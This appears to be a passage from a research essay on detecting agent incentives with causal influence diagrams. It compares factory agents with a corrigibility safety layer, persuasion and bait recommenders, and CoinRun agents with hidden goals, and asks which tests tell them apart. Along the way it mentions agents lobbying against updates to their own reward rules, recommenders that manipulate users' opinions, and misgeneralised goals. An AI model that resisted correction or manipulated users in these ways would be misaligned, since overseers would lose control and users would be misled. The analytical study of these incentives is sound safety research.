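An arrow drawn by a graphical rule doesn't separate the three agents. Kenton and colleagues give such a rule for cases where only the diagram is known. It adds a new parent to a node and checks whether this parent is still connected to the agent's later utilities, given the decision and what the agent observed. A new parent of $IP_1$ is connected to $R_1$ for all three agents, so the graphical rule draws an arrow from the terminal rule to the policy in each case.

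The full experimental procedure would also draw the arrow for all three agents. It varies every mechanism, including the reward function, and draws an arrow if the policy responds in at least one combination. One combination would give the safety-layer agent the baseline agent's reward function, and its policy would then respond to the terminal. The arrow therefore gives the same weak guarantee as "admits" in the path criterion. To tell the agents apart, the experimenter has to hold each agent's own reward function fixed.

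Under condition C2, a new terminal rule leaves the safety-layer agent's reward function unchanged, but a change to the rest of the factory alters it. If the factory could build 12 electric cars per step instead of 10, the agent would lose 13.68 instead of 17.1 from an update after the first step, and Holtman's formula would adjust the compensation to match. If the old compensation stayed in place, the agent would gain 3.42 from the update. The safety-layer agent's mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the rule for the rest of the factory to the reward function. The baseline agent's graph lacks this arrow, but the graph of the agent with the reversed subtraction has it too. By Kenton and colleagues' own standard, the arrow is also a warning not to rely on the usual graphical analysis.

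Like S2, the experiment on the terminal rule does not detect weak incentives, so it produces no arrow for the agent with $U=10D+X$. It also does not detect the lobbying in Holtman's second toy world.

Such experiments take a lot of computation because the experimenter usually has to retrain the agent for each new rule. With ten mechanisms and only two settings for each, checking one arrow can require testing 256 combinations of the other eight. A single response proves that the arrow exists, but if a limited set of trials finds none, the arrow may still exist. Holtman's proof settles the question for the safety-layer agent, but few trained systems have such a proof.

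### Which addition separates which pair

The table assumes that the analyst knows the environment and the training reward but can't look inside the agent. "Mechanism test" means changing one rule, keeping the reward function, and letting the agent choose its policy again.

| Pair | Full functions | Signs | Contexts | Split utility | Mechanism test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory agents | yes | only with the policy fixed | no | no | yes |
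| Persuasion and bait recommenders | yes | partly | yes | no | yes |
| $U=10D+X$ and $U=\tfrac12D+X$ | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Two matchmakers | no | no | no | no | only if ranking and knowledge vary separately |
| Two learning rules | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Coin agent and end agent | no | no | no | no | only if the agent can adapt |

The mechanism test for the recommenders is to change how posts affect opinion. If posts had no effect on opinion, the persuasion recommender would switch to neutral posts, while the bait recommender would keep showing polarising ones. An extra hundredth of a click wouldn't change this result, so the test is more robust here than a label on an arrow.

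Adding full functions to the diagram doesn't distinguish the two matchmakers, because their functions differ only inside the agents. An analyst who could read the learned models would need no new notation, because one model has an arrow from ranking to spending and the other has an arrow from knowledge to spending. Without that access, the analyst needs data on players whose ranking and knowledge change separately.

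Moving the coin to the start of the level would distinguish the coin agent from the end agent if both could choose a new policy in response. A real *CoinRun* network can't do this after training, and retraining it with the coin in a new place might change its goal. Researchers can only put the trained network in unfamiliar levels and watch where it goes.
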